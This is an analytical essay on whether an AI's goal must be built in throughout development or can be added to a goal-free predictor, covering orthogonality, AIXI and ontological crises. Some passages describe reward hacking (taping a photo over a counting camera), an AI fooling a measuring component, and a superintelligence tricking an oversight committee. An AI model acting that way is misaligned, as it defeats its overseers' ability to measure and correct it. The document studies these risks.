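# Must an AI's goal be built in throughout its development, and can a prediction engine have no goal?

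## The two claims and what they mean

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. It is capable enough to turn factories, cities and eventually everything within reach into paperclips or the means of making them. Paperclips stand in for any goal that people would regret giving to a powerful machine of this kind. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set it beside a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to show how different an artificial mind's motives could be from human ones. More generally, a maximiser is any system that picks the action it expects to yield the most of some quantity.

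One reply to the thought experiment is that programmers could build a machine that maximises paperclips only if they had paperclips in mind at every stage, when they wrote the parts that see, remember, learn and plan. This report calls this the built-in claim. If it is true, nobody will make a paperclip maximiser by accident or turn a finished AI into one by changing a setting.

The usual answer, the add-later claim, is that engineers could build a general prediction engine with no goal and give it one afterwards. A prediction engine, or predictor, is a system that outputs probabilities for data or events it has not seen.

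Several people have come close to making the built-in claim. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a discussion that the researcher Stuart Armstrong started on the forum LessWrong, one commenter granted that programmers could rig a machine to fill a simulated world with some object. He thought this would take an immense amount of work, because they would have to put in by hand much of what the AI ought to learn for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made a related point in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He knew of no technique for turning a powerful cognitive engine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a friendly AI, and he wanted builders to work with safety in mind "from the ground up". But he was talking about good goals, which are hard to specify. Someone could agree with him and still think that a crude goal, such as making paperclips,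 would be easy to add at the end.

Here is how the add-later design is supposed to work. Take a predictor that can answer questions of the form "if the machine does this, what happens, and how probably?" Write P(o | a) for the probability it gives to outcome o after action a. Now write a second, much shorter program around a utility function U, which is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher meaning more preferred. In this case U(o) is just the number of paperclips in outcome o. The short program goes through the available actions, works out for each one

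EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

and carries out the action with the highest total. An action with a 90% chance of 100 paperclips (and otherwise none) scores 90, an action with a 20% chance of 1,000 scores 200, and the machine does the second. Paperclips appear in U and nowhere else. Replace U with a count of postage stamps and the predictor stays exactly as it was.

The built-in claim contains the word "only", so one working design of this kind would make it false, at least for that design. The refutation doesn't need everything in the add-later claim. As long as its builders made it without thinking about paperclips, the predictor could have some unrelated goal of its own, though it might then be a troublesome component. But with ten choices at each of a hundred steps there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans, and no computer will ever go through them one at a time. If the design works only on a machine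 nobody can have, a defender of the built-in claim can reply that every paperclip maximiser that is practical to build still needs paperclips in mind throughout. Whether the design refutes the claim therefore depends on what "can be built" means.

### Four strengths of "it can be built"

People use the phrase for at least four different things.

1. **Possible.** A system with this goal could exist.
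2. **Buildable.** People could construct it, given enough time, money and knowledge.
3. **Cheap.** Constructing it costs little more than constructing a comparable system with some other goal.
4. **Likely.** Ordinary development, by people with ordinary aims, tends to produce it.

Anything likely is buildable, and anything buildable is possible. Very little follows in the other direction.

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Armstrong points out in *General purpose intelligence* that it works with any reward signal, so the choice of goal is unrestricted for agents on paper. But AIXI is incomputable, which means that no physical machine could run it. To partly address this, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being using its impossible resources to design an ordinary-sized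 AI that shares its goal. If the being would succeed, then such an AI can exist in our universe, whoever makes it. This is a decent argument that such AIs are possible. For AIs that people could actually build, Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely, not to have proved it.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that an agent pursuing paperclips exists somewhere in the space of possible designs, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or otherwise defective. He asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. A human would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, so a mind that simply wanted paperclips should have none either. This argument is about the thinking an agent has to do once it exists, and doesn't address how hard it is for developers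 to give the agent that goal rather than another. A paperclip maximiser could be as simple as any other mind even if no known training method reliably produces one.

In the LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai remarked that the way an AI is made limits which motives it can have. An upload, a digital copy of a particular human brain, would start with roughly human motives, and it seemed impossible to him to make one that cared only about filling the universe with paperclips. That would settle the matter only for uploads.

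Arguments about likelihood are a separate matter. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that, among agents that compete and improve themselves, goals that favour intelligence and keeping one's options open have a Darwinian advantage. If so, paperclip maximisers would be rare among the survivors of such a contest, but a well-funded team that wanted one could still build it.

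The built-in claim is strictly about what can be built. It says that a paperclip maximiser is possible only if its goal is built in throughout development. People find this reassuring because that route sounds as if it would take a lot of resources, which would make it unlikely. The add-later claim refutes the built-in claim if a predictor with a goal added later can be built at all, but the design is alarming only if it also takes few resources to build.

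### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Most arguments about paperclip maximisers appeal to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A machine that reasons superbly about how to make paperclips therefore counts as intelligent, even if making them is pointless.

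Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motives, because such motives take up memory. To have motives at all, a system may need to integrate them with the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can alter itself might also not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wants to be stupid. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult.

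The point about decision-making deserves more attention than Bostrom gives it. A file containing the word "paperclips" can serve as a goal only if the machine uses it when making choices and understands enough about paperclips to tell which choices lead to them. The two claims are largely about whether a goal acquired late in a machine's development can be connected to its decision-making that well.

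Bostrom's thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not the order in which they are put together, so it does not settle whether a goal must be built in throughout an AI's development. Perhaps every combination could exist, but only if the AI were developed around its goal from the start. Someone could therefore accept both the thesis and the built-in claim. A working predictor that accepted any goal would still be strong evidence for the thesis, and Armstrong argues this way from oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions.

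Critics complain that people read the thesis in several strengths and switch between them, defending it as a claim about what is possible, which is hard to deny, and then using it as if it showed that dangerous goals are likely. The name adds to the confusion because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* argued that if the thesis means only that an AI with a given goal is not physically impossible, it is trivially true, and it proves neither that all goals are equally likely nor that an advanced AI will have goals at all. The commenter thought that in practice people use it to tell a story in which a dumb AI with a silly goal becomes hyper-intelligent and keeps the goal.

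This criticism fits much of the debate better than it fits the original texts. Bostrom explicitly notes that even someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might not find it easy to give it a chosen goal, though such a goal is logically possible. Yudkowsky writes that orthogonality has no bearing on what a human researcher would want to build. Logical possibility is enough to refute the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine must turn out to be moral, which Armstrong wrote his paper to oppose, but it does not establish how probable any outcome is.

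### How developers train present systems

Developers of a modern AI choose a score and some data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the AI to improve its score on that data. They don't program it part by part, as the built-in claim implies.

A reinforcement learner learns from reward, a number that the training procedure trains it to increase. At each step the learner receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which code outside the learner computes. In the board game Go, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The learner begins by acting mostly at random. After each batch of attempts, the procedure adjusts the learner's internal numbers so that actions that led to more total reward than expected become more probable and actions that led to less become less probable. Some learners end up with only a policy, a learned rule that goes straight from situation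 to action without searching. Others also have a world model, which represents how the world works and what follows from an action, and a planner, which searches for actions that score well. Developers have to pick a reward before training starts, which seems to support the claim that a goal must be built in throughout development. However, *GPT x Paperclip Maximizer* questions whether training a machine directly on a goal like making paperclips would work. Every stone on a Go board affects who wins, but most things a machine encounters in the world, such as dogs, are only indirectly related to paperclips, so the reward gives the learner no feasible way to improve step by step.

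A language model is instead trained first to predict text. Developers gather a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a neural network assigns a probability to every token that might come next and receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the penalty, across trillions of tokens. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually train it first on examples of good replies, then apply reinforcement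 learning, with a reward that comes from a second model that predicts human judgements or from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

Building an AI to predict first and giving it aims afterwards appears to put into practice the claim that a goal can be added later. Whether it does depends on what counts as a goal.

### Four things called a goal

The most familiar candidate is the training objective, the score that training uses to adjust a system. Every trained system has one, including predictors, but the system need not pursue it. Redwood Research makes this point about reinforcement learning, where several quite different motivations would produce behaviour that scores highly. For example, a robot that earns reward whenever a camera counts a new paperclip might come to pursue paperclips, a high reading on the camera, or reward itself. It might also have no such unified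 goal, only a set of habits that work well in its factory. As long as the camera counts correctly, we couldn't tell these apart by the score.

A second meaning of "goal" is a representation of a target inside the system, which the system uses when it chooses. The function U in the paperclip program is the clearest case, because a reader could point to the line of code. A neural network has no such line, so researchers have to search the network for the representation.

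Armstrong defines goals by an agent's behavior, without reference to its internal workings. Informally, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. This definition is easy to test, but it is broad. A thermostat has a goal by this standard because it brings a cold room and a hot room to the same temperature, which is why the discussion of thermostats among LessWrong commenters became confused.

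Finally, a goal can be a ranking of the ways things outside the system might turn out. A chess program shows how this differs from the other meanings. It contains an explicit standard for good positions and reaches checkmate from thousands of different openings, but it has no preferences about anything off the board. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started trying to feed the hungry. AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, is harder to classify. Yudkowsky notes that its design only allows goals that are direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to rework it to have goals about, say, diamonds in its environment. Even so, it might change the world a great deal to get the inputs it prefers.

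In the add-later claim, a goal-free predictor is one with no preference about how the world outside it turns out. Such a preference is what makes the paperclip maximiser frightening, and an online *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" makes the same distinction. A goal-free predictor still has a training objective, and it may well contain machinery that serves accuracy. The objection that every predictor has a goal, namely to predict well, has force only if training for accuracy has produced something that would act on the world to become more accurate, for instance by making events easier to predict.

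## The case that a goal can be added at the end

Suppose a machine with the add-later design manages a small paperclip workshop. For the night, it can run one press, run both, or switch everything off. The predictor's forecast for one press is 500 paperclips and 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity. For both presses, the forecast is an 80% chance of 1,000 paperclips and a 20% chance of a jam that leaves only 200, with 30 kWh used either way. With everything off, the workshop makes no paperclips, but its burglar alarm still uses 1 kWh.

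| Action | Expected paperclips | Energy (kWh) | U = paperclips | U = −energy | U = paperclips − 20 × energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one press | 500 | 10 | 500 | −10 | **300** |
| Run both presses | 840 | 30 | **840** | −30 | 240 |
| Switch everything off | 0 | 1 | 0 | **−1** | −20 |

The 840 is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 200. If U counts only paperclips, the machine runs both presses. If U only penalizes energy use, the machine switches everything off. The last column subtracts 20 paperclips for each kilowatt-hour, and then the machine runs one press. The predictor's forecasts, in the first two columns of numbers, are the same in all three cases, and somebody can change what the machine does by editing one line.

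The people who built the predictor did have to make it forecast many features of an outcome, though they didn't need to know which ones would matter later. If it had forecast only paperclips, nobody could have switched the goal to saving energy without retraining it.

The builders also needed a predictor that predicts the effects of actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella in order to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain are correlated, so a predictor that had learned only correlations might give rain a high probability on days when the machine carries an umbrella. P(o | a) has to mean the probability of o if the machine does a. Learning this is harder than learning correlations, but the difficulty has nothing to do with the goal of making paperclips.

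The case for adding a goal late also assumes that searching over long plans is computationally feasible and that the predictor has no troublesome aims of its own. If both assumptions hold, the workshop machine is a counterexample to the claim that an AI's goal must be built in throughout its development.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that an AI has a separate utility function. His paper appeared as a draft on LessWrong in 2012 and in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* in 2013. He first argues that agents with more or less any goal can exist. He then turns to what people could build, arguing that people who can build human-level AIs can give them a broad range of goals, and that the same holds for superintelligent AIs.

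Armstrong thinks the second step is trivial for an AI with a utility function written into its program, because the programmers can substitute another function. But people also use utility functions to summarise the behaviour of a system that doesn't contain one, as an economist might do with a shopper, and editing the summary wouldn't change the system. Since neural networks may be like this, Armstrong looks for other ways to give an AI a goal.

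One of Armstrong's arguments starts from human motives, which already range from those of saints to those of serial killers and "instinctive accountants". He argues that people who can build AIs at all could build one with any goal that a person has had. They might then alter that goal. Armstrong imagines an AI modelled on a charity worker who is obsessed with saving the lives of people she never meets, and suggests replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". He admits that this is more speculative. It assumes that the worker's concern for lives is confined to one part of her mind and that the rest would work as well without it.

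Armstrong proposes another way, which is closer to adding a goal at the end. It combines the equivalents of a gunman and a victim in one AI. A gunman can make most people do almost anything. The victim's final goal is still to stay alive, but for the moment the victim works hard at whatever the gunman orders, and is no less intelligent than before. In Armstrong's AI, the victim is the larger part, a general AI that values its own survival above everything else. The gunman is a smaller part that measures progress towards the goal and punishes or erases the larger part if progress is poor. The smaller part doesn't need much intelligence, and engineers could write it last.

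But the larger part survives just as well by fooling the measurement as by making paperclips. Armstrong suggests that an AI with a human-like mind would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. This guess might be true of human-like minds, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same of other minds.

In the third step, a human-level AI with goal G asks an oracle what each decision would lead to, then takes the decision that best serves G. Armstrong concludes that the two together are a superintelligent AI with goal G. Similarly, a mediocre chess player who could ask whether each legal move leads to a forced win would never throw away a won game. But the chess player can list every option from the rules, whereas the AI has to think of its own, and it may be no better than a human at this even though the oracle gives it superhuman foresight.

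I find this the most persuasive part of the paper on this question, because nobody needs to think about paperclips while building the oracle. The human-level AI isn't essential, since a determined person who wanted paperclips could ask the same questions. Anyone who rejects the argument has to say either that such oracles are impossible or that their answers would stop being useful to someone with the wrong goal. For a superintelligence that isn't an oracle, Armstrong also proposes that a committee of human-level AIs devoted to G check everything it does. He concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to trick any committee.

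The abstract of Armstrong's draft said of human-level AIs that "we can build them with any goal", but the published abstract says only that people could build them with "an extremely broad spectrum of goals". The published text still says that builders could almost certainly produce a human-level AI with any goal a human can understand. It also adds a section on practice, which points out that a real team with particular methods will probably aim at a narrow range of goals and may miss. A broad spectrum is enough to refute the claim that a goal must be built in throughout development, as long as the spectrum includes making paperclips, and nothing in the paper suggests that it doesn't.

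### How much difficulty a goal adds

Yudkowsky goes further than Armstrong. In his strong form of the orthogonality thesis, he claims that a goal adds no difficulty to an agent's thinking beyond the difficulty of working out how to achieve it. Some goals, unlike making paperclips, are hopeless for any agent. Nobody can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and nobody knows how to steer the universe so that a cryptographic code computed from its quantum state comes out as zero.

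Yudkowsky's argument for the strong form bears on whether the goal can be added last. A paperclip maximiser has to work out how many paperclips a plan would produce and which plan would produce a lot of them. Both are questions of fact. Yudkowsky argues that a machine can get the facts right whatever it then does with them, so a predictor built for no particular purpose could supply the answers.

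Yudkowsky argues that if knowing about electromagnetism would help a competent paperclip maximiser make more paperclips, it will work this out and study the subject, so its builders don't have to add curiosity as a second goal. He is answering the objection that a machine devoted to paperclips would have no curiosity about such subjects and would fall behind machines that did. His answer seems right for a machine that is already competent. A machine that knows too little to guess what is worth learning might still do better with some general curiosity, but that is a reason to train the predictor broadly, which the add-later design does anyway.

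Yudkowsky says the thesis is about some possible design, not every design. It allows for architectures, such as AIXI-tl, that can take only certain goals. Finding one kind of AI that resists a late change of goal therefore wouldn't refute the claim that a goal can be added later. The workshop machine also doesn't show whether the AIs that companies build will accept a new goal as easily.

As evidence that suitable designs exist, Yudkowsky points to mathematical specifications of agents that leave the utility function open. These need impractical amounts of computing power. The most advanced, as of early 2017, took time that grew roughly as a double exponential of the size of the statements they reasoned about. He says that anyone who thinks all AIs must end up valuing sapient life has to claim that researchers can make such designs efficient for that goal but not for paperclips, which would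 be a strange coincidence. But researchers may never make this kind of design efficient for any goal, and practical AIs may have no open slot for a utility function.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high. He would use "very likely" for the weaker claim that an agent with any given goal could be at least half as efficient as the best. Yudkowsky reports one of Christiano's worries, that a powerful system that retrains itself might be able to keep only goals that are direct functions of its sense data, because only those would be easy to check during the retraining. Paperclips would then be a harder goal to keep than a high number on a paperclip counter.

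### AIXI and the reward channel

The same gap, between paperclips and a reading on a counter, appears in AIXI, the ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, but who can hold every possible game in his head at once. At each step k the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, until a final step m. It chooses its next action by this rule:

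aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum is the predictor. It runs over every computer program q that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly a given sequence of observations and rewards, including all those the agent has already received. Each program is a guess about how the environment works, and its weight halves with each bit added to its length ℓ(q). A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple guesses count for much more than complicated ones. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima represent the agent taking the best action at every later step.

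*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only on average across all computable environments, weighted in this way. Another agent may earn more reward in a particular environment.

On paper, then, AIXI looks like a machine whose goal can be added at the end. All the learning happens in the equation's sum over programs, and the goal is in the bracket, where somebody could replace it. Armstrong accordingly wrote in his 2012 draft that AIXI and its relatives work for any utility function.

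A commenter told him that this was false. AIXI maximises a reward that arrives through its senses. One could rewrite the bracket to use some other function of its sense data, but paperclips are not sense data. They would have to appear inside the programs q, which have no fixed place to look up the number of paperclips because they can represent the world in any way. One might track atoms, another might track objects, and a third might produce the right camera images without representing anything we would recognise.

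Armstrong accepted the correction. In the printed paper he makes the claim only for reward signals, and says that anyone can pair such a signal with a measurable goal. He grants in a footnote that measuring a goal raises "subtle issues with the symbol grounding problem" (how a symbol comes to refer to a particular thing in the world), but sets them aside.

That footnote sets aside a large problem. Suppose a camera counts paperclips and sends AIXI the count as its reward. Making paperclips raises the count, but taping a photograph of a million paperclips over the lens also raises it, and is easier. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general problem, which researchers call wireheading, where an agent that maximises a reward signal does best by seizing control of the signal. Such a machine might still be very dangerous, for example because it would try to stop anyone from removing the photograph,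 but it would not be a paperclip maximiser.

Another commenter on Armstrong's draft concluded that solving problems in general and caring about the real world are separate engineering problems, and that people will probably solve the first without solving the second. This supports the idea that people can build a powerful engine with no goal in the world. But it also means that the second program, which looked like a single line in the workshop example, could be a serious project.

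Someone else in the thread asked why the programmers couldn't just set the reward equal to the number of paperclips the machine believes exist. The machine would then gain nothing by fooling itself, because it would judge that plan by its present beliefs, and according to those the plan produces no paperclips. Others replied that AIXI's reward comes from outside, so this is a different machine, and that most of the difficulty lies in defining "number of paperclips". The programmers need a rule that assigns a number to any physical state of the world, and it must give the same number for a thousand paperclips in a box however they are arranged.

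Still, the suggestion was a good one. Demski and Garrabrant describe a kind of agent, proposed by Daniel Dewey, that scores each plan by applying its current utility function, U, to the plan's predicted results. If a plan involves replacing U with a function that always returns a huge number, the agent still judges the plan by U and gives it a low score. They remark that many attempts to stop wireheading fail, but that the problem vanishes with this change. The problem of specifying U remains. The workshop machine is an agent of this kind, as long as its U applies to paperclips and not to predicted pictures of paperclips.

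Later work has widened the range of goals that an agent like AIXI can have. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions. They prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function, roughly one where events in the far future make little difference to the total. Part of their motivation is that alignment researchers may want a utility function that is "modular and user-specifiable". This helps with the photograph, because the history includes the machine's action of taping it over the lens, and U could assign a lower value to every count that follows.

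It doesn't extend to paperclips in the world, though, and one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples helps to show why. At each step, an agent can take a safe action that earns 1, or a risky action that earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending its history before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of one half, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe is then worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, because rewards stop when the history does. Wyeth and Hutter point out that with a more general utility function, someone who interprets the end of a history as death has to decide how much a history that ends early is worth. But paperclips still exist after the machine that made them is gone. A goal about paperclips has to cover things the machine never perceives, so U has to depend on what is inside the world model.

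### Writing a goal over a learned model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens to such a goal when the model changes. An ontology, in this sense, is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. Its goal now refers to something that its model doesn't contain, and until somebody resolves this the agent can't tell which plans are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

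Ontological crises are, if anything, a reason to add a goal late, though people sometimes cite them as a difficulty for doing so. De Blanc's agent had its goal from the start, and the earlier programmers write the goal, the more the agent's model will change afterwards. But waiting can make the goal harder to write. De Blanc notes that programmers who write a utility function by hand have to understand the agent's ontology, which they usually will if they designed it but may not if the agent learned it from experience. A late goal can also run into a crisis if the machine keeps learning after it receives the goal.

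He proposes translating between the two models. Let φ map each state in the new model to the state in the old model that it most resembles, or to probabilities over old states if the match is unclear. If U scores states of the old model, then U(φ(s)) scores a state s of the new one. To find φ, a program looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the models' behavior match as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

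De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end, as one would expect.

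The example is easier than it looks, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If the goal had been the old second location instead, the same map would give the new second location a score of 1 and the new middle one a score of about 0.5. The procedure produced that 0.5, since the old goal didn't cover the middle location and nobody decided that it was worth half as much. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it covers only a certain class of models and isn't practical for large ontologies.

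Paperclips may be easier than temperature. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which are about things like tables and chairs. People who learn quantum mechanics don't stop wanting chairs, because their wants never depended on what chairs are ultimately made of. A predictor that can forecast what happens in a stationery factory probably needs something in its model that plays the role of a paperclip, whatever it has learned about physics. But in 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still counted ontological crises among the open problems, along with how models at different levels fit together.

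*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an exact condition for success. It represents an ontology as a function that turns a possible course of events into a list of numbers, one for each feature in the ontology. If λ̂ is the AI's ontology and λ is the human's, a linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ such that Ψ(λ̂(x)) = λ(x) for every course of events x. This means that each number in the human's list is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the AI's list.

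Suppose the AI's model has one number for steel paperclips and another for plastic ones, while the programmer thinks only of paperclips. Then Ψ adds the two numbers, and the programmer can define U over the AI's model without changing the model. Suppose instead that the model lumps paperclips and staples together as bent wire. It then describes a world with a thousand paperclips and a world with a thousand staples in the same way, so no translation could separate them. The builders would have to improve the predictor with paperclips in mind.

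In that situation the built-in claim would be partly true, but only because the predictor was not very general. A predictor that could forecast office supply orders, or what happens when someone tries to staple with a paperclip, would already have to distinguish the two. The more serious difficulty is that the definition takes both lists of features as given. In a large trained network the programmer has no such list, and has to find the number for steel paperclips, if there is one, among billions of unlabeled others.

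If an oracle answers questions in ordinary language, U could be its answer to "how many paperclips will there be?", and the oracle would do the translating. The programmer would then have to trust that the answer matches what the oracle's model predicts and not, say, what a person looking at the camera would believe. People can check this for tonight's output of the workshop but not for a plan that no one has tried, and a maximiser will often favour such plans.

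But even a poor translation may be enough for a crude goal. If U did not distinguish paperclips from staples, for example, the machine would fill the world with both.

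## The case that the goal must shape the whole system

The workshop machine had three actions to choose from and a single night to plan. Suppose it now has to plan twenty hours ahead, with ten options every hour, such as ordering wire, oiling a press or selling some stock. It then has 10²⁰ plans to compare, and a computer that scored a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to score them all.

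A practical planner has to ignore almost all of these plans. It can drop most of the options at each step. If it keeps the two most promising options out of ten, about a million plans remain (2²⁰), and the same computer scores them in a thousandth of a second. It can also look only five steps ahead, which leaves 100,000 short plans, and estimate how good the situation is at the end of each one.

Both methods rely on guesses, and the goal determines which guesses are good. Suppose the two options the planner keeps at each step include the best one 95% of the time. The best plan then has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of surviving all twenty steps. But if the planner learned which options are promising while pursuing an unrelated goal, it might do no better for the new goal than picking two options at random. The best plan's chance of surviving would then be 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. In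 real tasks, many plans are nearly as good as the best one, and some rules, such as preventing fires in the workshop, are useful for almost any goal. The loss would therefore be smaller, but the planner would still lose much of its efficiency.

The estimates depend on the goal as well. Write V(s) for the value of being in situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from there to situation s′. Then

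V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

and at the end of the plan V(s) is just U(s). The utility function enters only at the last step, but it determines every earlier value. A storeroom full of wire is worth a lot if U counts paperclips and next to nothing if U counts postage stamps. Once a planner has learned such values from long experience, the goal affects nearly everything it does, even though the programmers wrote it down in one place. This is the best reason for thinking that a goal must shape a whole system.

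### Changing what counts as winning

Suppose a chess program has three parts. One contains the rules, one searches through sequences of moves, and the third is a neural network that estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The network learned by playing millions of games against itself. Now suppose the goal changes, so that a player wins by getting his own king checkmated.

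The rules for moving the pieces can stay the same after this change, and so can the search procedure, which works the same way whatever it is searching for. The network's estimates become misleading, because they favour protecting the king. The programmers might try to fix this by reversing the estimates, so that a 90% chance of winning becomes a 10% chance. This works for finished games but fails earlier, because the estimates are based on both players trying to win at ordinary chess. In a type of chess puzzle called the selfmate, White has to force an unwilling Black to give checkmate. White usually has many more pieces than Black, since it takes a lot of force to leave Black with no other legal move. An extra queen therefore probably helps under both goals, but the reversed estimates would favour giving it away.

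The program needs a new network to play well again. But the programmers can get one by changing the rule for winning and rerunning the self-play, and whoever wrote the search procedure didn't need to foresee the new goal. The goal has to shape the network that guides the search, but the network can learn it late in development. In chess, the change requires little besides computing time.

Outside chess, practice is slower and mistakes can do more damage, but a machine with a good predictor could do much of its practice inside its own forecasts. The workshop machine could simulate thousands of weeks and learn which situations tend to lead to a lot of paperclips. This works only if the forecasts stay accurate over long periods, because a planner that practises in a faulty simulation learns to exploit the faults. If the forecasts were inaccurate, adding the goal late would be difficult because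 the predictor was poor, and thinking about paperclips earlier would help only if it improved the predictor.

### Why engineers give up flexibility

Beren Millidge makes a more general version of the argument in *Orthogonality is expensive*. He says people often assume that a general AI would have a separate world model, planner and reward function, so that engineers could replace any of them without changing the others, but many reinforcement learners don't have this structure.

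Planning from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computation, so many learners instead store the results of planning in a policy. Similarly, a commuter saves effort by no longer consulting a map after the first week, but if his office moves, he will go to the wrong building out of habit. In the same way, a policy for one reward may be very bad for another.

Some learners lose even more flexibility. Millidge's example is the early work on deep Q-learning, in which a single network learned from start to finish on one reward. Such a network contains only information that helped it earn that reward, and nobody can recover the rest from it later. Replacing the reward is therefore not enough, just as a workshop predictor that forecast only paperclips couldn't have served the goal of saving energy.

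Engineers accept these losses when they want a machine for one task or a few similar ones. A machine that could take any goal would have to learn and store facts that might never matter, and it couldn't use shortcuts that work only for a particular task. Millidge concludes that complete separation of the parts is one end of a trade-off, and that we shouldn't expect it by default.

This seems right about specialised machines, but it is unclear how much the trade-off matters for general ones. Millidge connects it to the no-free-lunch theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But the problems we face are a small and orderly selection of all possible ones. Making paperclips, making staples and running a profitable factory all require much the same knowledge of metal, machines and people, so learning enough for all three might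 be only slightly harder than learning enough for one. Millidge says the important question is how steep the trade-off is as systems become more general. He doesn't estimate this, but he thinks it could determine whether the future contains one general AI, several, or very many specialists.

Millidge also distinguishes two meanings of the claim that any intelligence can be combined with any goal. It could mean that engineers can design an AI for any goal, or that they can build one AI that switches between goals while it runs. He argues only about switching. He originally made this distinction in a footnote, but agreed to move it into the main text after a reader complained that design was the core of the orthogonality thesis.

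The add-later claim falls somewhere in between, because the goal arrives during development, while engineers can still train the machine further. If they start with a pure predictor, they have no old policy to remove. They still need a predictor that knows about many things, and they have to train the planner once they have chosen a goal. Both could take a lot of resources, but neither requires the people who build the predictor to consider the paperclip goal.

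Psychologists have a test that helps to tell a stored habit from a goal. In a version described in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), experimenters move the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat that used to run to the old place stops doing so after very little further training, they take this as evidence that it represents the goal. If it keeps running there, it looks more like it is acting from habit. According to the essay, the ability to combine goals with knowledge of the world is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can combine the two goals and train accordingly. A policy that contains only the results of past planning can't do this for a new pair of goals.

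Engineers can recover some flexibility by making the goal an input during training. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) describes robots whose network receives the current state, a target state, and a query that marks which features of the target matter. For a task about where a cube should be, the query might select only the cube's position, and the network then receives filler values for the other features. Changing the query changes what counts as success without changing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

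The training method, called hindsight relabelling, treats the state a robot reached as though it had been the target. A failed attempt to put a cube on the left becomes a successful example of putting it on the right. The robots thus learn to pursue many goals without their builders knowing which one a user will want.

This result partly supports both sides. The robots could take new goals only because the builders planned for changeable goals from the beginning. But planning for goals in general is much less demanding than planning for paperclips, which is what the built-in claim requires. The robots' range is also limited, since a query can only pick out features that the builders included, and no query could express "as many paperclips as possible". A language model that takes instructions in words has a much wider range, and one reader of Millidge's post suggested that such models can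 pursue roughly any goal that a human might plausibly have.

### Motivation without a separate module

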